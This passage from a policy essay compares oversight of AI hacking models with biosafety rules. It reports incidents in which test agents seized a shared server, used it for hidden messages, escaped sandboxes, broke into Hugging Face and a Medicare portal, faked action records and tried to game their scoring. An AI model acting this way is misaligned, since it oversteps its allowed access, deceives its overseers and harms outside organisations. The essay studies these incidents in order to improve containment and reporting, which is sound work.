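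The lab could also try to remove hacking ability from its models. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data from the model's training before releasing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model on three new practice networks and reported the result in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The model might have done even better with the missing data, but the cut clearly didn't make it safe, which supports Zhuo and colleagues' claim that much of the ability comes from general reasoning. If removal did work, it would also deprive defenders of the tool.

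The proposal fails this criterion on current evidence. Either relaxing refusals or training on repairs might help defenders nearly as much, and the lab has no published comparison showing otherwise.

### Would others do it anyway?

The second criterion requires a credible threat, which for a hacking model comes from other developers. If attackers will soon be able to download an equally capable model, defenders have a good reason to prepare for it.

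In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as models from February. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a practice network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which gives the seven-month estimate. AISI considers that result weaker evidence because it had fewer practice networks than short tasks.

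Other measurements are broadly similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October, and AISI's December results suggest that it has "broadly held." But the choice of test matters. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 percent in a joint UK–US study in July, while leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. Yet CAISI found Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight hacking model a month before.

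GPT-6 Astra's system card dates from September, so if the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Half a year is valuable to a company like Mozilla, which fixed hundreds of flaws in a single month, but much less useful to organizations that adapt slowly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, one critic of open models says a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

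The proposal therefore passes the second criterion, but the comparison with a wild virus is flawed. A flu strain does not evolve sooner in nature because a laboratory has made it, whereas other AI developers can copy a leading lab's methods or train on its model's answers. A lab that advances the frontier may therefore hasten the threat it cites as its justification. Every developer can also justify its training by pointing to the others, so a criterion that accepted this argument without limits would never stop anyone. Z.ai could have used the argument for GLM-5.3, although it did delay releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

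### A rough sum of harms and benefits

A reviewer could adapt Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation to the cyber model. If attackers got the model, they would have the ability about six months before they could get it from an open-weight model, so the training would not create a permanent new danger.

Only the six-month gap in this table is based on measurements. The other figures are assumptions chosen to show how the sum works.

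| Assumption | Central figure | Plausible range | Result across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until an equal open-weight model | 6 months | 4 to 7 months | Expected harm of $200 million to $350 million |
| Chance that attackers get the model early | 5 percent | 2 to 10 percent | Expected harm of $120 million to $600 million |
| Share of later damage that the extra repairs prevent | 10 percent | 0 to 30 percent | Benefit of $0 to $1.8 billion |
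| Extra damage per month once attackers have the ability | $1 billion | $0.1 billion to $10 billion | Harm and benefit both change 100-fold |

With the central figures, the expected harm is 5 percent of six months' damage of $6 billion, or $300 million. If the extra repairs matter for the first six months after the open-weight model appears, they would prevent 10 percent of that $6 billion, or $600 million, and the training would be worthwhile.

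The monthly damage has the widest range, but it multiplies both sides equally, so it can't change which side is larger. Using the same figure for both sides ignores how many attackers have the model, since one gang with a stolen copy would probably do less damage than everyone with a free download. An average also hides rare disasters, such as an attack that cuts off a region's power for weeks.

The decision depends most on the share of damage that the extra repairs prevent. If that share is below 5 percent, the harm exceeds the benefit. It could well be that low if the general model would have found most of the same flaws, or if the most vulnerable organizations didn't install the patches.

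The sum also leaves out the possibility that the training helps competitors catch up. If an open-weight equivalent arrived one month sooner, attackers would do about $1 billion of extra damage, more than three times the expected harm from an early leak. The training would then do more harm than good under the central assumptions.

A lab could measure part of the benefit before asking to train another cyber model. It could count the flaws that its existing cyber model finds but its general model misses, and check six months later how many users have installed the patches.

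## Can a hacking model be contained like a pathogen?

The methods used to contain pathogens only partly work for hacking models. AI labs can copy the layered barriers, emergency procedures and incident reports of a high-containment laboratory, though AI labs often lacked these in 2026. But unlike a virus, a hacking model can search its sandbox for weaknesses, so a sandbox that held one model may not hold the next. AI developers can switch off an escaped model as long as nobody has copied the weights, an advantage virologists don't have with an escaped virus.

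### How biosafety levels work

US laboratories sort their precautions against accidents into four biosafety levels, which a manual from the CDC and NIH describes.

| Level | Typical microbe | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary good practice on an open bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and cabinets for work that could splash or spray |
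| 3 | The bacterium that causes tuberculosis | All open work in cabinets, two sets of doors, and air that flows inward |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets, in an isolated zone |

The right containment level for a microbe depends on how easily it infects people, how ill it makes them, whether a vaccine or treatment exists, and what the researchers plan to do with the microbe.

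Biosafety labs use several barriers because any single one will sometimes fail. If a worker at level 3 spills a flask inside a cabinet, the cabinet's airflow carries the droplets into a filter. If the cabinet fails, the room's inward airflow still keeps the droplets out of the corridor. A torn glove doesn't make the fans more likely to stop, so all the barriers are unlikely to fail at once.

Staff train before they handle dangerous microbes, and laboratories rehearse emergencies. Federal inspectors visit laboratories that hold select agents, and those laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release to federal officials. These measures don't prevent every mistake, as the 2014 accidents showed.

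### What AI labs have borrowed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 introduced AI Safety Levels, which are modeled loosely on biosafety levels and require stronger safeguards as models become more capable. In May 2025 the company applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

Biosafety levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels both match precautions to the hazard, but they guard against different things. A biosafety level mostly describes the lab and how people work in it. AI Safety Level 3 mainly addresses customers misusing a model and outsiders stealing its weights, and deals less with isolating the model during tests. Anthropic also wrote its own levels and decides which one applies to each model.

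Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its hacking tests had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. This is like handling tuberculosis in a good biosafety cabinet in an ordinary office, with little else to contain the bacteria if the cabinet fails.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its July test to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, so that it could design suitable safeguards. It ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym with the usual filters off. Each agent was a copy of one of the two models, working on one task in its own sandbox. The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

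That server became the way out. OpenAI gives this sequence of events in its technical report:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Attacked the server during training when they lacked files they needed, then used it to leave notes for one another | Did not yet recognize the pattern |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | An internal team noticed notes and forbidden internet access around this time |
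| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server during a hacking test | Received an alert, but on-call staff let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it stopped working | Found the takeover, rebuilt the server and blocked the known weakness |
| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet within about a day | Had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
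| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | Received another alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | Linked the activity to Hugging Face, told the company, then told the public |

The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used logins that its users had accidentally exposed online. They read some internal data and copied four private collections of source code. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

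Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data.

A laboratory's barriers are independent of one another, but OpenAI's sandboxes all relied on the same server, so agents that took control of it could get around the other controls. The warnings also failed to reach the right people. Responders knew on 27 June that agents were using the server as a message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of this even after the server failed in July.

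The restart on 7 July was probably the worst decision. By then staff knew that agents had seized an internal server, and they had closed the route they knew about. In a biology laboratory, repairing the leak might have been enough, because a virus, unlike an agent, does not search for another way out.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

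Most of the trouble began with tasks that had no solution. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. When agents could not succeed honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI describes the break-in as a search for the answers, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it.

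The agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. About 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The fakes they found were small trials, and they could not rule out subtler ones. Inspectors of a biology laboratory may also encounter records falsified by staff, but a pathogen cannot falsify records itself.

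OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out the warnings in May and the takeover of its own cloud systems on 19 July. The scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used.

The investigators had only six days on site, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on that same model. The investigators checked its work where they could, but warn that it made mistakes and might have described the agents too charitably.

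Still, they received more than a thousand unredacted records and took no payment. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their analysis was 91 pages long, and OpenAI's was 37. Their analysis is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't replace an inspection of the laboratory.

### OpenAI's new barriers and alarms

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network control around them. It is also isolating or replacing shared services like the package server. With both changes, as in biosafety, an agent that gets past one barrier should still meet another.

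OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to more of its training and testing. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company is judging the system on an incident whose details it already knew.

OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm could have made a large difference on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets and gained control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud. A pause at 12:33, when the new limit would have run out, would have come before both.

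It is less certain that the rule would have helped on 27 June, since someone in the same position could still dismiss suspicious activity as a normal part of the hacking test. OpenAI is writing clearer rules about which behavior requires escalation and building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

### Escapes that needed no clever hacking

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. Willison (2026) quotes the company's count of six runs out of 141,006 and notes that the earliest incident was in April.

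Alspach (2026) describes the three cases in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. One model got into a live database. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded. The third scanned about 9,000 targets.

No model had to break out, because an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude had been told that it had no internet access. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The mistaken connection resembles the 2014 accidents in which staff sent out dangerous samples that they believed were harmless. This kind of mistake is also the easiest to prevent, because someone can check the connection before a test begins.

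Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A biologist performs far fewer experiments than that in a career, but an AI lab can repeat a test thousands of times in a week, so even very rare failures will occur.

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. No barrier had failed, because the model's own behavior was the only safeguard. In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case of a Claude model entering outside systems without permission.

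OpenAI's breach of an Australian government portal also happened outside a hacking test. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an internal agent was researching medical spending on 19 June when it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

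A reviewer would have put research on medical spending in the lowest risk category, but the agent doing it could hack and lacked the usual safeguards. This is a serious problem for any system that reserves strong containment for hacking tests.

### Halting work and reporting within 24 hours

Under the 2026 biology policy, investigators must halt research and report it within 24 hours once it "may meet" the definition of DGOF research, even if they are unsure or haven't finished an analysis.

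If a similar rule had applied whenever a model might have broken out of its sandbox, OpenAI would have had to stop the affected work around 26 May, when an internal team saw forbidden internet access. That was more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the team had missed the importance of that access, the alert of 27 June would have given OpenAI a second chance to stop. By 5 July, when staff found that agents controlled the server, there could have been little doubt that the rule applied.

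An outside body would also have known about the problem before the restart. It might have approved the restart anyway, but OpenAI would have had to explain why blocking one route was enough.

The rule would have helped Australia less at first, because nobody had noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. The company emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, four weeks later. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports officials' anger at the delay. A 24-hour limit would have required the email by 13 August.

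OpenAI sent its email promptly, but to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. The biology policy reduces the risk of a misdirected report by naming who must receive it. A rule for AI would need a government office that is always staffed. It should also require the developer to notify the organization its model attacked, because the victim can change its passwords only if it knows about the break-in.

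Twenty-four hours is much less time than California or New York allows AI developers to report, so the first report would often contain errors. That seems acceptable if the developer can correct it later, since the purpose is to stop the damage.

Penalties need more care. In biology, an institution can lose its funding for failing to recognize dangerous work. A similar penalty would encourage AI labs to monitor their models, but it could also discourage them from searching old records. Anthropic found its incidents by searching voluntarily. A regulator could punish late reporting severely and be more lenient about breaches that a lab finds and reports promptly.

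### A virus does not look for a way out

A virus escapes a laboratory when equipment breaks or a person makes a mistake. It may evolve, but it can't learn the layout of the building, so inspectors can certify the laboratory, return a year later and expect the same precautions to work against the same virus.

A sandbox has no such lasting rating. OpenAI's agents found a new route within about a day of the restart and shared what they had learned with one another. Each new model may also find flaws that the last one missed. A certificate would have to name the model used to test the sandbox, and it would expire when a stronger model arrived. Before outside testers begin a series of tests, Anthropic now asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.

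Training makes containment harder, because a model that is rewarded for an escape may become more likely to try again. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits systems increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The model was sometimes rewarded for succeeding that way. Some of the agents involved in July had also trained while the earlier message board and the route to the internet were open.

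Anthropic tested this effect by training a model on 80 practice tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to get a better score. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

This suggests a form of containment that biologists also use when they work with a weakened strain that can't survive outside the laboratory. An AI lab can likewise train a model to stay in bounds. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack off-limits systems when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. But these methods only change how likely a model is to try. ExploitGym already instructed agents to use only the flaw they were given, and hundreds ignored the instruction.

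### Switching a model off

In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents acted over the internet without needing to take the model weights off OpenAI's computers. Because the models were running there, OpenAI could end the attack by stopping the runs. Health officials have no equivalent way to stop a virus once it is spreading from person to person.

After stopping the test, OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had also shut down all work with that family of research models and locked their weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed copies from their old locations and began changing the encryption keys. A model stored this way can't run until someone with a key loads it again.

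But a lab has to know where every copy is. On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family that had been used little. Biology labs have also lost track of their stock, as with the forgotten vials of smallpox.

Switching off a model also doesn't undo what it has done, so cleaning up after it can be as important as stopping it. Removing a malicious package from a public site leaves it on the computers that have already downloaded it. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain control of the package server.

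### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals the model's weights can run it on other computers, make more copies and train away its refusals, and the developer can't switch any of those copies off. Such a theft is the closest parallel to the release of a virus, although the copies still need expensive hardware and people to run them.

Under the 2026 policy, biosecurity includes keeping track of dangerous agents. Vials are easier to track than model weights, because a stolen vial is missing from the freezer, while a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. Someone who steals a virus also needs skill to keep it alive and grow it, but a copied file works exactly as the original does.

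Having access to a model is less dangerous than having its weights. In April 2026, a few people in an online forum reportedly got into Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a source's claim that they used it regularly, though not for hacking. Anthropic controlled the service they were using, so it could cut them off, which it could not have done if they had held the weights.

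Anthropic has since reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Blocking outgoing traffic suits AI particularly well. Unlike a tube of virus, which fits in a pocket, the weights of a leading model are so large that copying them out takes time and a lot of bandwidth, which gives defenders something to detect.

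The two dangers can also combine. The agents that took over part of OpenAI's cloud in July were trying to complete a test, but a thief trying to steal a model's weights would also need control of a lab's internal systems. A sandbox therefore has to protect both the weights and outsiders from the model.

### What would full isolation cost?

Most hacking tests can be fully isolated because the practice networks are simulations, which a model can attack without the internet. Anthropic now asks testers to run hacking tests offline by default, with a single connection to the computers that run the model. A model could still escape through that connection, but it is much easier to monitor than a shared server.

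Training is harder to isolate. A model may practice on many kinds of tasks, some of which need web pages or software packages. A lab can store copies in advance, but it will sometimes miss one. The first warning at OpenAI came from such a gap. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that linked to online files, which it could not open because its internet access was blocked. It then attacked the package server to try to reach them.

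So cutting the connection can give a model a reason to break out, unless the lab also checks that every task is possible. That checking can take a lot of work. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month to rebuild the system that runs them, and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems. Some flawed tasks still got through later, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings.

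So far, companies have mostly given up time and staff. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks, and that a number of high-risk tasks were still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and temporarily stopped developing most new features. These are large sacrifices for competing companies, but both continued to release leading models.

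A completely sealed data center would be harder to run. Staff would have to bring in data and software through a checked route, work on site or through a tightly limited connection, and fix faults without outside help. Research would be slower, and a lab that sealed its data center while others didn't would fall behind. That is a reason to require sealing at all the leading labs at once, or to reserve it for a few kinds of work.

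Isolation also can't last for a model that the lab means to sell. Laboratories don't plan to release the Ebola virus from level 4 containment, but customers will connect a commercial model to the internet on the day of its release. Isolation only gives the lab time to test the model and train it to behave. A research model that will never be sold could stay isolated for as long as it exists.

A graded system could require the strictest isolation for the strongest models whenever their safeguards are off, including during training. Weak models like those from CTF-Dojo could run in an ordinary sandbox. The isolation level would have to depend on what the model can do rather than on its assigned task. If it depended on the task, the agent that broke into the Medicare portal would still have been at the lowest level.

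## What should be published or shared, and what held back?

A software flaw is usually safe to publish once the software's maker has had time to fix it. Publishing the weights of a strong hacking model is usually unsafe, because nobody can recall them and no single patch would protect people from the model. Training methods and practice tasks fall somewhere in between. Flaws in encryption are a harder problem, because replacing a weak algorithm can take years. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on one algorithm in full. In December it joined OpenAI in withholding even the names of other algorithms in which their models had found weaknesses.

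### The fight over the ferret papers

In December 2011 the NSABB, the US biosecurity advisory board, reviewed the two papers on making H5N1 spread through the air. The National Academies report that the board unanimously opposed publication unless the authors cut parts of the methods. The board also wanted a way to give the missing details to researchers with a legitimate need for them.

By the end of March 2012 the board had changed its mind and voted to publish revised versions of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Its members had learned more about the research, and also that the government couldn't make anyone withhold the details. Francis Collins of NIH, on lawyers' advice, had told them that the board had no authority to redact a manuscript.

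The government's position was weak because of a policy that President Reagan set in 1985, under which fundamental research stays unrestricted as far as possible and the government controls anything too sensitive to publish by classifying it. But the government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or has commissioned. An agency can write limits on publication into a grant, but by late 2011 the two teams had already finished their experiments and written their papers.

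Sharing the details selectively looked just as difficult. Experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012 concluded that there was no practical system for doing so. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists and officials around the world qualified, send them the details and keep every recipient from passing them on. Some participants also thought that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, since the teams had used no new methods.

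There were legal obstacles too. US export rules can apply to details cut from a paper, so an American might need a license to share them with a foreign colleague. If the government held the details, anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and officials could refuse only if the details were classified or otherwise exempt.

Critics complained that the WHO had invited so many flu virologists that the outcome was never in doubt. Virologists did have an interest in open publication, but they were also best able to judge whether a colleague could work out the withheld details.

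The WHO participants acknowledged that a system for selective sharing might one day be useful for other research. Five years later, there was little sign of one. As of June 2017, no federal agency had reported using redaction under the 2012 DURC policy, and no international institution was responsible for overseeing such research.

### What the 2026 policy asks of journals

The U.S. Government's 2026 policy leaves extra review of risky papers to the journals. Authors must describe the precautions they took, the status of their institution's review and any limits on information attached to their funding if a journal tells them to identify such research in their cover letters. Journals "should consider" setting up their own review procedures, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than ordinary peer review, but neither is compulsory.

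The funding conditions have more force because a researcher has to accept a risk mitigation plan to get the money. The plan can include a duty to warn a journal before submitting the manuscript, which is much better timing than in 2011, when the argument began after the work was done. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security.

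A clause about journals would do little to restrain an AI company, which can post a paper on its own website without an editor's approval. Academic conferences do review work like CTF-Dojo, but their reviewers mostly look for novelty. Happe and colleagues point out that in offensive security, even a minor improvement with no scientific novelty can be alarming if it makes attacks cheaper.

### How computer security handles a new flaw

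Security researchers have argued about publication since at least the 1990s. Supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish every flaw at once, so that users would know about it and the software's maker would have to act. Makers preferred to hear first. Coordinated disclosure is the compromise most of the field now uses:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the maker.
2. The maker confirms it and writes a patch.
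3. The researcher publishes the details once the patch is out or a deadline has passed.

Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the technical details. If the maker releases a patch in that time, Project Zero normally waits until 30 days after the patch to publish, so that users can install it. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and makers, normally allows 45 days. Without a deadline, a maker could ignore the report and leave its customers exposed.

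Publishing a security flaw usually helps defenders because the flaw is already in people's computers, and a criminal may have found it first. Users who read about it have a reason to install the patch, and other makers can check their own products for the same mistake. By contrast, the ferret papers described viruses that did not exist outside two laboratories.

AI creates reasons both for and against shortening these deadlines. If one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, which favors a shorter wait. Attackers also need less time to exploit a flaw after a fix appears, as the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed. But models already report more bugs than human maintainers can easily check, and a shorter deadline won't help a volunteer with hundreds of reports fix them faster. A lab that sends a tested patch with each report would help more than one that only cuts the deadline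 to 30 days.

### When publication helps attackers more

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers were borrowing their views on openness from computer security. They argued that disclosing a software flaw often favors defenders, but that nobody should assume the same of AI research. The answer depends on several questions:

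1. Would attackers or defenders get the knowledge anyway?
2. How well could each side understand and apply it?
3. Would publication get more people working on a defense?
4. Is there an effective defense to find?
5. How hard would it be to get that defense to everyone who needs it?

The answers to the last three questions favour publishing a software flaw, because publication prompts a repair that the maker can send to every user. Many harmful uses of AI have no such remedy. For example, no patch can stop people from being fooled by a program that imitates a relative's voice on the telephone.

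Hacking models don't fit neatly on either side of this contrast, because they are AI research but they attack software. Developers can patch each flaw a model finds, but this doesn't remove the model's ability to find more. So the answer depends on what a lab proposes to publish.

| What a lab might publish | Would attackers get it anyway? | What else would they need? | Is there a fix? | Sensible default |
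|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single flaw | Quite possibly | An exploit, which a model may write | Yes, a patch | Publish after a patch or a deadline |
| A training method | The basic method is already public | A good model, computing power and skilled staff | No | Publish the general idea, but not a leading lab's full recipe |
| A set of practice tasks | Yes, if it uses old contests and patched flaws | A model to train and some computing power | Only for the flaws in the tasks | Publish old tasks, and share new ones with approved researchers |
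| Weights | Probably within months | Hardware to run them | No | Withhold while the model is well ahead of public ones |

Decisions about publishing training methods should distinguish ideas from recipes. CTF-Dojo revealed little about which computers to attack, and it let university researchers study cyber training without a large budget. By contrast, a competitor with a strong open-weight model could follow a full account of how OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber. The harm from an equivalent model arriving even one month earlier could outweigh the benefit of the training. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep such details private, so a rule against publishing them would be a small burden.

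Practice tasks are harder to judge because the same tasks can be used to test a model or to train one. Outsiders need public tests to check what companies claim about their models. In July 2026, Anthropic and academics at three universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of tasks that measures how well models attack encryption. Another developer could use it to train a model. That risk seems acceptable for ciphers that researchers have studied in public for years, but would be greater for a set of unpatched flaws with working exploits.

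Model weights take the least extra work for an attacker to use, but they also help defenders who can't get access to a company's best model. The case for withholding weights weakens once an equally capable model is public, since withholding a second one would keep very little from attackers. This argument doesn't justify releasing the first such model.

### HAWK, which Anthropic published

HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which browsers and other programs use to check that a website or message is authentic. Its designers meant it to be post-quantum, or able to withstand attacks by the large quantum computers that people may one day build. They had submitted it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a candidate for a new standard.

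Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) described how Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours. The model discovered a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key by a factor of about 67 million, from about 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but users would have needed keys twice as long to get the promised security.

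Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June about its attack on the scheme, and gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. It then published the paper, including code that demonstrates the attack, and posted the finding to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

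This was an easy case for publication. Nobody was using HAWK, so publishing the flaw gave attackers nothing to attack, and NIST runs its competition so that people will find such flaws before a standard is final. Withholding the flaw would have been more dangerous, because governments and companies might have adopted the weak method.

Publishing the code also let other people check the claim. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that an attack that runs from start to finish in a few hours is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. More theoretical results take much longer to verify. On the same day, Anthropic published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Mythos Preview found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month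 to be confident that it was correct.

The company ended its announcement by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use, and within months it had to answer a version of that question.

### The weaknesses that two companies kept secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did not name an algorithm but said NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and the public faced no immediate threat.

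The best reason for this secrecy is how long the defense could take to spread, which is the subject of Shevlane and Dafoe's last question. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing them means moving to different algorithms. The two companies don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, and many other organizations have older equipment and fewer engineers. An attacker who learned the methods now could have years to use them.

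Withholding the names of the weak algorithms is harder to justify, but there is a case for it. Naming an algorithm would show rival mathematicians, and their models, where to look. It would also help defenders less than usual, because the advice is to move to the post-quantum standards whichever older algorithm is weak.

Still, secrecy hurts defenders, because an organization that can't replace everything at once doesn't know which systems to replace first. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the findings weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke an algorithm completely. Without that information, people online spread rumors that common forms of encryption had failed and that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

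Outsiders also can't check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. If the companies have an attack that runs from start to finish, they could prove that it works without revealing how. A panel of cryptographers could generate a key pair, give the companies only the public key and see whether they can recover the private key. The panel would learn which algorithm was weak, but not the method. An incomplete attack would need a slower, confidential review.

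Anthropic had done something similar days earlier with a different discovery. In November it privately showed several cryptographers its findings about lattices, which underlie some post-quantum standards. It published the findings on 30 November, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of respected cryptographers, published its own assessment. The group found no practical break, because the proposed attack would need more computation than known attacks.

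Knodel (2026) praises the group in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* and asks journalists and commentators to wait for such assessments. But rumors spread before this assessment came out. The group had put up a website listing its members and promising a statement, and some people took this as evidence of a catastrophe. Even so, the wait lasted only days and ended with a paper that anyone could read.

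The December secrecy has no announced end. By contrast, Project Zero has since 2025 normally announced, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the disclosure deadline expires, while keeping the technical details private. The AI companies could likewise set a date for reviewing what to release, or promise to publish once certain critical systems have moved to new algorithms.

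Such a commitment matters more for a company than for a university. Virologists build their careers on published papers, so the 2011 system favored openness. An AI company loses little by keeping a discovery private, and the government it consults includes an agency that breaks other countries' codes. Some findings may therefore stay secret long after the danger has passed.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against ending the search for such weaknesses. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about disclosing discoveries but not slowing the research that produces them. She writes that confidence in a code comes from its surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption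 products, but her argument rests on a long record of open testing. The two labs' statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, that would support her second point, because a third lab could find them too.

### Access for approved users

The NSABB's idea of sharing with people who have a legitimate need works better for a model than for a paper, because a scientist who has read the missing part of a method will always know it. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer keeps the weights, can record what they do, and can end their access at any time.

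OpenAI has vetted tiers for this purpose, including Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak Red. Approval can matter a great deal, because GPT-5.6-Cyber carries out most of the offensive requests that the general model refuses.

Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations. It later divided access by function. Willison notes that Fable 5 is more likely than Mythos 5 to refuse to turn a flaw into an exploit. He thinks a model that can exploit flaws is much more dangerous than one that can only find them. So a lab can let the public search for flaws and reserve exploit development for approved users, although a determined attacker can build on what the public version finds.

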